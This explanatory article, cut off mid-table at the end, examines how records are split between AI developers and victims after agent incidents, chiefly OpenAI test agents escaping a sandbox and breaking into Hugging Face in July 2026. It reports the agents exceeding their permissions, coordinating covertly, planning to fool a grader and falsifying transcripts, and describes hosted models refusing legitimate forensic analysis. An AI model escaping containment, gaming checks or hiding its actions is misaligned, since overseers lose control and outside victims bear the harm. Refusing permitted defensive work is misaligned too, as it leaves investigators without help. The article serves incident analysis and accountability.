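# Information asymmetry between AI developers and the victims of their models' actions

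## Who holds which records after an AI agent causes harm

In economics, information asymmetry means that one side in a dealing knows more than the other about something that matters to both. It arises between the company that trained an AI system and any person or organisation the system harms. The company usually has a detailed written record of the system's instructions, actions and reasoning, while the victim has whatever traces the system left on the victim's machines.

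Agents have made this gap a practical problem. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can run code, send internet requests and log in to accounts as well as write text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions and instructions. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an event with an ordinary AI system may consist of one input and one output, while an incident with an agent involves a sequence of reasoning steps, tool uses and contacts with outside systems. An investigator needs most of that sequence to understand the incident. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

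### The parties

The developer is the company that trained the model. Often a second company, the deploying business, puts the model to use, for example as a booking assistant or a coding tool. An infrastructure provider rents out the computers and network connections it runs on. Other companies may also be involved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The test environments belonged to a partner firm, Irregular, which then began its own investigation.

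A harmed party is any person or organisation harmed by an AI system's actions. It need not be a user or customer of anyone who built or deployed the system, so it may have no contract with the developer, no account and no access to a support line.

A national CERT (computer emergency response team, also called a CSIRT) is one of two public bodies that may become involved afterwards. It helps victims of computer incidents in its country and passes on warnings. It starts with no records of its own and depends on what others tell it or publish. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a notice from Thailand's team dated 21 July, retold Hugging Face's public statement. Ten days later, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed OpenAI's disclosure that the agents had affected more outside services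 than OpenAI first reported.

A regulator can have a right to information that the harmed party lacks. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model carries systemic risk has 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office, or two days for the most serious kind. She was writing about DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that OpenAI agents had used as a message board for about two months. In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when.

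### What an agent run leaves behind

A run starts with instructions, usually a system prompt that applies to every run, followed by the specific request. The model writes a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text before and between its actions. It also sends commands and requests, known as tool calls, and gets results back. Meanwhile, network equipment logs connections, and monitoring software may raise alerts.

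A transcript is the full record of one run, including the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. An activity log is a less detailed, time-stamped list of actions, such as commands, requests and files touched. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses "activity log" for every input and output, including reasoning, so two people who ask for "the activity log" may expect different things. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommended keeping such logs before the current incidents, as a way to tie an agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices and to trace the source of a harm.

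An invented example shows how records of a single incident can end up with different parties. A travel agency runs an agent on rented cloud computers and asks it to delete old test databases. The agent finds a password that somebody left on a public web page, tries it, and gets into a database belonging to a veterinary clinic in another country. Mistaking it for one of the agency's old test databases, the agent deletes it.

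| Record | Developer | Travel agency | Cloud provider | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chain of thought | Yes | A summary at most | No | No |
| Tool calls and results | Yes | Yes | No | Only the commands that reached its server |
| Network logs | Traffic between the agency and the model | The agent's outgoing connections | Addresses, times and volumes | Incoming connections |
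| Monitoring alerts | Its own | Its own | Its own | Its own, if any went off |

The developer sees the tool calls even though the agent runs elsewhere, because the model writes each call and reads each result as text that passes through the developer's servers. The clinic sees a login with a valid password from a cloud address, followed by a delete command. A careless employee or a vandal would have left much the same trace. The table has no column for the CERT or the regulator because they hold no records until one of the listed parties sends them some.

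The developer keeps the records marked "yes" in its column for only a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If the travel agency had such an agreement, the agency would hold the fullest copy of the record, if any copy existed.

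### Four things the harmed party may not know

The clinic may not know that an AI was involved, whose AI it was, what the AI did, or whether the same thing will happen again. It could learn one of these things and still not know the rest.

Victims can easily miss an AI's involvement. Anthropic found three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and the two it reached had not detected the activity. According to software developer Simon Willison's timeline, agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. The public learned that AI agents had written them only in September, after outside researchers had gone looking for such activity.

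A victim that recognises an agent may still not know who was running it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which drew on more than 17,000 recorded events, correctly described an autonomous agent system but noted "used LLM still not known". Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruder was using a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

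*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven published stable identifiers and address ranges that a website could use to check a visitor. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that developers must make their agents identify themselves, because a site otherwise cannot tell a legitimate agent from a malicious bot. However, agents that identify themselves are sometimes refused access. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested popular and obscure websites and found that about one in five refused declared AI agents, and that most of the refusals stopped once the agent claimed to be a browser. Better labelling would help with ordinary commercial agents, but it would help less in a case like Hugging Face's, where the agents had got out of a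 test and nobody had meant them to be on the internet.

Even if the victim learns the developer's name, its logs cover only its own systems, so it cannot use them to find out where copied data went or why the agent accessed its systems. In one of Anthropic's cases, for example, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a test in which it had to break into a made-up company. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used to gain further access.

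From the company's side, this was a malware attack. The transcript shows that the model wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued itself into believing that it was in a simulation. The credentials were stolen either way, but the model's reasons affect what the company should do next. A criminal might sell the credentials or come back in a month, whereas the model in this run was trying to get the answer to a test. Reasoning text is imperfect evidence of motive because, as Ezell and colleagues caution, it does not always match the process that produced the action. But a harmed party normally has no evidence of motive at all.

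Whether the harm will happen again is the hardest question for an outsider to answer. In an ordinary security incident, the weakness is in the victim's system, and patching it makes the victim safer. The clinic should change its password too, but the reason an agent was deleting strangers' databases lies outside the clinic's systems. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into system factors (training, system prompt, harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent met) and cognitive errors, such as misreading a situation. They also match types of record to these causes, and the model's reasoning, its actions, and metadata such as timestamps are relevant to all three. The victim has none of these records except for the actions that touched its own systems.

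DseWiki's moderators deleted pages in June, but the agents kept going and made backup copies of the threatened pages. On 22 June the activity fell to zero, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, Willison writes. The moderators had no explanation for why it stopped, and another burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July.

### How this differs from an ordinary hack

Pustozerova and colleagues describe security reporting outside AI as assuming a malicious attacker who exploits a weakness and a victim who operates the weak system. The attacker hides the record of the attack by wiping logs and routing traffic through other people's machines, and does not cooperate with investigators, so they have to reconstruct the attack from the victim's side.

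After an AI agent causes harm, an identifiable company has the transcripts on its own storage. Unlike a burglar, the company may not have wanted the harm and may be willing to help investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that in the Hugging Face case OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought.

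However, the company may not know what its records contain. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days before. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. If these had been customers' runs stored for only 30 days, the April records might well have been gone. A harmed party that makes an early, precise request can therefore prompt the developer to search its logs and stop deleting them.

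The company may also know about an incident and not disclose it. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials learned of the wiki activity weeks before the public did. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the company's reply, which said that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already made public, and that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting such events. Nolan notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose them. Nolan (2026) reported two days later, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, that outside researchers had since found at least 12 more affected websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher.

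The contrast with an attacker who hides records is imperfect, because AI agents sometimes falsify theirs. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale.

One way security teams already share what they know is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which they tell a vendor privately about a security flaw and agree on when to publish it. The CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Guide to CVD* is a standard manual for this practice. CVD deals with flaws in products, and the roles listed in the guide (finder, reporter, vendor, deployer, coordinator) don't include anyone already harmed by an incident.

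Incident sharing means passing on facts about a past attack or accident so that others can search their own systems for the same intruder. The most useful facts are indicators of compromise, such as an address, a file hash or an account name. Anthropic gave PyPI the indicators for its model's malicious package.

### When the model is unreleased

The public could not use the model that drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI describes it as an internal-only research model used by a small number of its staff and comparable in scale to its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol.

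When the developer both trained the model and ran it, the travel agency's column in the table above does not apply. No second company has its own copy of the instructions and tool calls, or its own reasons for wanting the truth known. An infrastructure provider or a testing partner may still hold fragments of the records, but the developer holds everything else.

When an unreleased model causes harm, less public information about the model is available too. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report state the exact model version and link to its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and test results. An unreleased model usually has no system card. It also has no outside users whose complaints might reveal a pattern, and neither the harmed party nor a computer emergency response team (CERT) can open an account and try to reproduce what happened.

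A harmed party can study a released model more easily and at least has a name to look up, but the public version may behave differently from the one that caused the harm. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took part in the intrusion ran with reduced safeguards and without the classifiers (automatic filters) that paying customers get, so a test of the commercial product might not show the same behaviour. Anthropic named the models behind two of its three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. In the third, the model scanned some 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's web application, and Anthropic identified it only as "an internal research test model".

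## The Hugging Face intrusion as each side saw it

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test used tens of thousands of agents, each running on either an unreleased research model or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment with no internet access, but hundreds got out and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in running the test.

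For a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in, and nobody at OpenAI had noticed what was in its own transcripts.

Each row below gives what staff at the two companies knew or did on the day, leaving out what they worked out later. The OpenAI column is based mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The Hugging Face column is based on the company's disclosure of 16 July and the longer technical timeline it published later that month.

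| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | No reported sign | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | No reported sign | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the research network; on-call staff let the test run on |
| 4–5 July | No reported sign | An overloaded server fails, and responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it |
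| 11 July | Agents enter production systems; security tools raise signals that nobody connects | No alert |
| 13 July | The security team cuts the intruder's network access | No alert |
| 16 July | Announces a break-in by an autonomous agent system running an unknown model | Has not linked the break-in to its own agents |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, which is a customer | Asks whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
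| 19 July | Still does not know whose agents they were | An alert leads staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems; staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Learns that the agents were probably OpenAI's | Makes the link while comparing notes with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Supplies a comment for OpenAI's announcement | Publicly names its models as the cause |
| 27 July | Publishes its technical timeline | Has contributed to the timeline |
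| 5 August | – | Describes the message board and its origins at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | – | Publishes its technical report, on the same day as METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, publish theirs |

### The signs inside OpenAI

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to access the internet through Artifactory, the program that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages. It failed, but it left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found these notes and began writing their own. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

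Around that date, an internal team saw some of this happening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report of the same day uses "could have" instead of "should have".

The alert of 27 June came closer to stopping the agents. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Eight days later, after Artifactory had failed under the agents' traffic, responders found the administrator-level break-in. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

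OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point or see why the agents' communication mattered. Part of the information gap was therefore within OpenAI. If a victim had phoned those leaders on 6 July, they could not have told the victim what another OpenAI team had seen in May.

By then the agents had also left traces on Hugging Face's platform. On 13 May an agent tried a Hugging Face access token that somebody had exposed online. On 26 May agents used six such tokens to create a repository, and one of them set up a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. It would have looked to Hugging Face like account holders using their accounts.

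This early part of the chronology comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but METR's investigation did not cover the May training incidents or OpenAI's handling of the alerts. The public also learned of the warnings late. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the Black Hat talk date by date and includes neither the late-May sighting nor the 27 June alert. Both became public on 26 August, 60 days after the June alert, and made the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

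### From entry to attribution

Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems by uploading a dataset designed to make the company's servers reveal secrets. According to OpenAI, the servers returned the first secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and an agent first ran its own command there at 16:07. Less than 13 hours after that command, agents had administrator or machine-level access in several parts of the infrastructure.

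*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, dates the last recovered action to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That is about 58 hours after the first secrets were stolen, which fits Hugging Face's own figure of "roughly two and a half days", which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

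Attribution took much longer. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, so each delay can be measured to either date.

| Counting from | Days until Hugging Face knew | Days until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting by OpenAI staff (about 26 May) | 55 | 56 |
| Monitoring alert (27 June) | 23 | 24 |
| Discovery of the compromised server (5 July) | 15 | 16 |
| Entry into Hugging Face (11 July) | 9 | 10 |
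| Containment (13 July) | 7 | 8 |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | 4 | 5 |

The first row could start earlier. The oldest trace OpenAI lists is a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April, 92 days before the public attribution, but nothing indicates that anybody noticed it at the time.

In the week after containment, Hugging Face had to plan for an unknown and presumably hostile attacker, even though the intruder was gone. It went to law enforcement, began replacing secrets well beyond those it knew the intruder had taken, and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Some of that work would have been sensible whoever the intruder was, but Hugging Face had no way to ask anyone whether the attack was over.

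OpenAI was still running the tests after the Hugging Face attack, and the agents turned back to the company's own research systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC that day, six days and three hours after the last recovered action in the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had known on 13 July that the agents were OpenAI's, a phone call might have ended the tests most of a week sooner.

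OpenAI also found out partly by luck. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to its fuller August account, the alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing tied them to Hugging Face. OpenAI found the link a day later, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face's intruder had taken the same ones. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, that alert would not have gone off.

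OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour knowing what had happened. Even so, it implies that the agents' reasoning text contained usable warnings by 10 July. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests.

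### Actions, workers and agents

The three figures given for the size of the attack (about 17,600, 41 and about 700) count different things, and each comes from a party that could see only some of what happened.

The largest record is Hugging Face's. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of the company's technical timeline, which gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. An action is roughly one command or one submission. Hugging Face recovered the actions mostly from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a launchpad. It retrieved those logs while fighting off the intrusion, then matched them against its own.

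Many of these actions therefore did not touch Hugging Face. The daily figures from noze are 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The first two days account for 28% of the total and came before the agents got into production. The total may also be too low, because agents reached the internet by several routes and Hugging Face could count only what it had recovered.

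OpenAI's figure of 41 is the number of Hugging Face's production workers on which agents ran code. A worker is one running copy of the program that processes uploaded datasets. Several workers can share a machine, so Axios may overstate the number of machines when it refers to 41 servers. The figure also doesn't measure how many actions the agents took, since their control program checked for new commands every five seconds and a single worker could carry out many of them.

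METR's figure counts participating agents, each of which was one run of a model on one benchmark task. About 1,200 agents used the message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have counted them from outside, because the board was inside OpenAI and the agents shared stolen credentials and the same launchpad. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", in the singular.

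Some agents never touched Hugging Face's production machines and only read what other agents had already taken from them, so the average of 25 actions per agent (17,600 actions divided by 700 agents) means very little. METR's count is also approximate, because its staff had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The companies' accounts of the damage only partly overlap. In the summary that Schneier reprints, Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark. A month later OpenAI reported that the agents had also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

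### Dates on which the sources disagree

OpenAI's report dates its enquiry as a customer to 17 July, while Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk dates it to 16 July. The written report is more reliable, and the speakers may have combined the events of two days.

Sources give three different publication dates for Hugging Face's technical timeline. Elastic and noze give 27 July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) linked to it on 28 July as just released, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives 29 July. The 29 July date must be wrong, because OpenAI's update of 28 July already links to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

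When the attack started depends partly on what counts as the start. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when agents regained internet access. The first action Hugging Face recovered came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California.

The two companies' timelines also disagree about when agents first ran commands on the launchpad, and this discrepancy is harder to explain. In noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, agents were running commands there with full administrator rights from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. In OpenAI's table, they first ran code there at 08:30 and first confirmed administrator rights at 11:34. Time zones do not explain a gap of four hours and 29 minutes. Either one company's record is incomplete, or the companies are counting different events as the first.

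### The request for the agents' traces

The public knew little of this in July. On 24 July, eleven days after containment, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it the day before, saying the investigation was still under way.

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that around then Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces (the records of what they did) so that the entire research community could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences.

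OpenAI replied that a technical report would follow "in the coming weeks". As of 27 July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026). By then it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets defenders use its models for security work, and was helping with the forensic investigation.

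Ticong argues for releasing the traces because a company's report can explain only what the company believes happened, while the traces would let others check. The Next Web points out that OpenAI might refuse because full traces would show competitors in detail how its models behave without their usual restraints. OpenAI would also have to edit the traces before publishing them, partly to protect Hugging Face, because the agents passed Hugging Face's live credentials to one another.

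The dispute over motive supports Delangue's side. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first statement gave the same explanation. METR read the agents' reasoning and disagreed. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from its own servers.

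On 26 August OpenAI released part of what Delangue had asked for. Forlini observed that OpenAI's 37-page technical report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, any code snippets, and the more chilling agent messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat. The accompanying blog post does quote some short pieces of reasoning and some message board posts. OpenAI allowed METR to publish no more than thirty snippets of raw reasoning from the transcripts it had shared with METR.

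A month later, on 25 September, outside researchers from several small organisations published their own collection. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* draws on evidence the agents left in public places and comes with a dataset that anyone can download. It reports, among other findings, that agents searched Hugging Face's Slack, its internal chat system, for information about their own evaluation. The dataset does not replace the transcripts on OpenAI's storage. As of early December 2026, nothing on the public record shows that OpenAI has released those transcripts in full or provided the $100 million of computing power.

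## Working out that an AI agent did it, and whose

Clément Delangue knew whom to ask for the agents' traces because OpenAI had come forward. When no developer comes forward, the harmed party has to save its own logs, work out whether the intruder was an AI agent, extract details that another company could search for, and take them to the developers most likely to be responsible. By 16 July, Hugging Face had done most of this but had not identified the developer, and no public account describes it asking any developer before OpenAI made contact.

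### Saving the evidence

When an attack passes through other companies' systems, the victim's own logs show only the last stage. Hugging Face could reconstruct the earlier stages because it had logs from the launchpad, an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to the internet without a password.

Records like these can disappear quickly. OpenAI lists public paste services, webhooks and short-lived tunnels among the channels its agents used, and the operators of such services may keep few records for long. A victim should therefore list every outside service that appears in its logs and ask each operator, on the first day if possible, to preserve the files and access records. Hugging Face retrieved the launchpad's logs itself, but a victim that enters someone else's server to do this may be breaking the law, so asking the operator is safer for most victims.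 Operators can be helpful. *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (noze, 2026) reports that Hugging Face shut the launchpad down together with the outside vendor.

The owner of a suspicious address may have done nothing wrong. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Reuters reported that the agents had accessed Modal's systems. Hugging Face then amended its timeline to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure; the weak point was a Modal customer's application.

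The victim should also copy its affected machines before cleaning them. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, and rebuilding a machine destroys any evidence on it.

### Signs of an agent

Hugging Face's first disclosure described an autonomous agent framework, apparently built on a harness for security research. Its security team later explained some of the signs that the intruder was an AI agent in a talk to several hundred security executives. Evron hosted the talk and lists the signs he noted in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*. The intruder tried many routes at once, including some that no human would take. It followed brilliant attacks with very basic actions, and it tended to repeat attempts that had already worked. The logs contained invented output and comments that read like a model's reasoning, and strings from a benchmark appeared throughout.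 The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) has a similar list.

Both lists came after OpenAI's announcement and describe a single case, so other victims should use them cautiously. Speed is weak evidence, since ordinary scanning software is fast too. Evron also notes that when agents use Hugging Face legitimately, it looks much like an attack. Written comments about what to try next are more useful evidence, because a conventional script doesn't produce them.

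The intruder's goal is also a clue. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, said it was browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical timeline, told readers that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud provider was in a mode that only simulates the action. Evron estimates that the attacker spent $100,000 on model use, a sum few criminals would pay for the answers to a test.

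Together, these details suggest that somebody was testing a model. But Hugging Face did not have them all in order by 16 July, and even correctly guessing that it was a test would not have shown which of several companies was responsible.

The clean-up was more expensive because Hugging Face did not know what the intruder was doing. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, explains in a post for SANS, a security training company, that the agents had scattered benchmark code across Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face rebuilt so much because the responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a computer. A developer that recognised its own test material could have told them what much of it was. Hugging Face could then have chosen whether to rebuild the machines, though it might still have done so to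 be safe.

### Refusals by commercial models

A log of more than 17,000 actions is too long to read by hand in an emergency, so Hugging Face turned to AI. It first tried hosted models, which run on the provider's servers. Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and Hugging Face said they refused a large part of the work.

To ask a model what an attack did, an investigator has to paste in the attack's real commands, malicious code and messages to compromised machines. An attacker who wants help improving the code would paste in the same text. Hugging Face wrote that the providers' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* gives a political reason for the filters' strictness: the Trump administration had made limits on cybersecurity capabilities a condition of releasing the models.

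Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Analysis agents went through the full log to build a timeline, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. No attack data or stolen credentials left the company.

The model also helped with decryption. The agents had cut stolen data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it, so a simple search of the logs missed many of the secrets. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), an unofficial summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the key had leaked across the logs, and Hugging Face found about four times as many secrets after recovering it. Each secret had to be replaced and could also be compared with a developer's records.

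Hugging Face estimated that AI let it do in hours what would normally take days. Evron's takeaway from the talk was that the response would have taken weeks without coding agents. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time the refusals added.

The workaround suited an AI company with its own hardware and staff who knew how to run a large model. The veterinary clinic described earlier would have neither, and would need a forensic firm or its national CERT to have a model ready. DeGrazia argues in *When Frontier Models Say No* that investigators should learn to use local models because they keep evidence private, cost less on large volumes of data and aren't subject to a provider's content restrictions. She teaches a course on using them, but doesn't recommend relying on them alone. Lee adds that a team should test its fallback model before an incident. Hugging Face said much the same,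 and stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Some providers now give approved defenders access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's trusted access programme removes the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but Hugging Face was admitted only after the attack. A company that applies during an incident may not get an answer in time. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. In July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 members that promised to develop open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort for open models.

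Defenders outside the United States can also lose access to US models. SANS reports that in June 2026 a US export control directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government later reversed the directive, but Tom's Hardware reports that Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. A national CERT that relied on either model would have lost it without notice. A victim that sends its logs to a hosted model may also be handing evidence to the company whose agent attacked it. Running an open-weight model on the victim's own machines avoids both problems, even if it is less capable.

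### The match of 20 July

While cleaning up after the break-in on the company's own research systems, OpenAI's responders found a file that led them to an account on an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to someone who had no part in the tests and whose password or key had leaked. From 9 to 13 July, the agents had used it to store stolen credentials and attack files until they needed them.

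The responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files they had preserved from the account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It then reported that the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server had also appeared in its investigation.

The hostname is better evidence of who was responsible than the credentials or the staging account, because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran. Two unrelated intruders could find the same leaked credential. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. A match on a secret that existed only inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much harder to explain as a coincidence, but OpenAI does not specify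 which kind the two matching credentials were. The staging account has a similar weakness, because its login details had also leaked. Together, in the same few days, all three left little doubt about who was responsible.

Hugging Face may have had its most useful clue, the hostname, before it knew what the hostname meant. Only OpenAI's technical report mentions the hostname, and it doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed it. The hostname might have been in the launchpad's logs from the start, or Hugging Face might have searched for it only after OpenAI called. It may also have been an internal name that an outsider would not have recognised. It could have reached the logs through the agents' own searches. ZenML reports that they searched public code and Hugging Face's services for names of infrastructure they could see in their own environment. Such searches can reveal to outsiders where an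 agent came from.

A third company with the same name in its logs could not have made the connection from what Hugging Face published either. The published timeline refers only to a package proxy and doesn't name Artifactory, and the public replay of the attack has the hostnames and indicators removed or replaced with generic ones. There are good reasons to do this, since a published hostname can attract new attackers.

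The match also depended on comparing details rather than summaries. On 21 July, when both companies already agreed that they were describing the same incident, The Record observed that their accounts of how the agents got in differed materially. OpenAI wrote of stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. Later reports showed that the agents had used all three. Someone with only the two summaries could reasonably have concluded that there were two attacks.

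### Asking "is this yours?"

A harmed party can use the same comparison without waiting for the developer to call, but it first needs a list of companies to ask. Axios reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had also said their models hacked real systems during testing, so the victim of an attack like this one has at least three developers worth contacting. If the logs name a benchmark that only some of them use, that might shorten the list.

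A general question would probably not have worked in July. If Hugging Face had asked whether the agents were OpenAI's when the company got in touch on 17 July, the person on the other end could honestly have replied that they knew of no connection. The query has to contain something that the developer can search for:

- the times of the activity in UTC, with the busiest minutes marked;
- addresses, hostnames and the names of any staging accounts;
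- distinctive text, such as benchmark strings, file names or the format of the intruder's messages;
- fingerprints of the credentials that the intruder used or took;
- a request to search training and test runs as well as customer accounts, and to keep anything that matches.

The fingerprints should be cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a credential, but if the credential is long and random, nobody can feasibly recover it from the hash. The two sides can therefore compare hashes without sending each other live secrets, which matters when one of them may have an intruder on its network.

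Searching for machine names and addresses may produce few matches. In this case, each new sandbox started with a random hostname and a fresh identity, according to ZenML. The agents kept the same message format and reused encryption keys across the campaign, so these are better to search for.

A developer's denial that its model was involved is weak evidence unless the developer explains what it searched. If the intruder ran an open-weight model, the company that trained it would usually have no logs of its use.

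### Making agents traceable

Several proposals would spare victims some of this work. *Visibility into AI Agents* recommended agent identifiers, which show the other party in an interaction that it is dealing with an AI agent, and which one. An identifier can be as simple as a label that the harness adds to each web request, but anybody can copy a label. To prevent this, the harness can sign each request cryptographically, and the website can check the signature against a key that the developer has published. Alternatively, a developer can publish the ranges of internet addresses from which its agents connect. Developers could also staff a contact point for people asking whether an agent is theirs, which would need no new technology.

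| Proposal | Use in 2026 | With the agents that attacked Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
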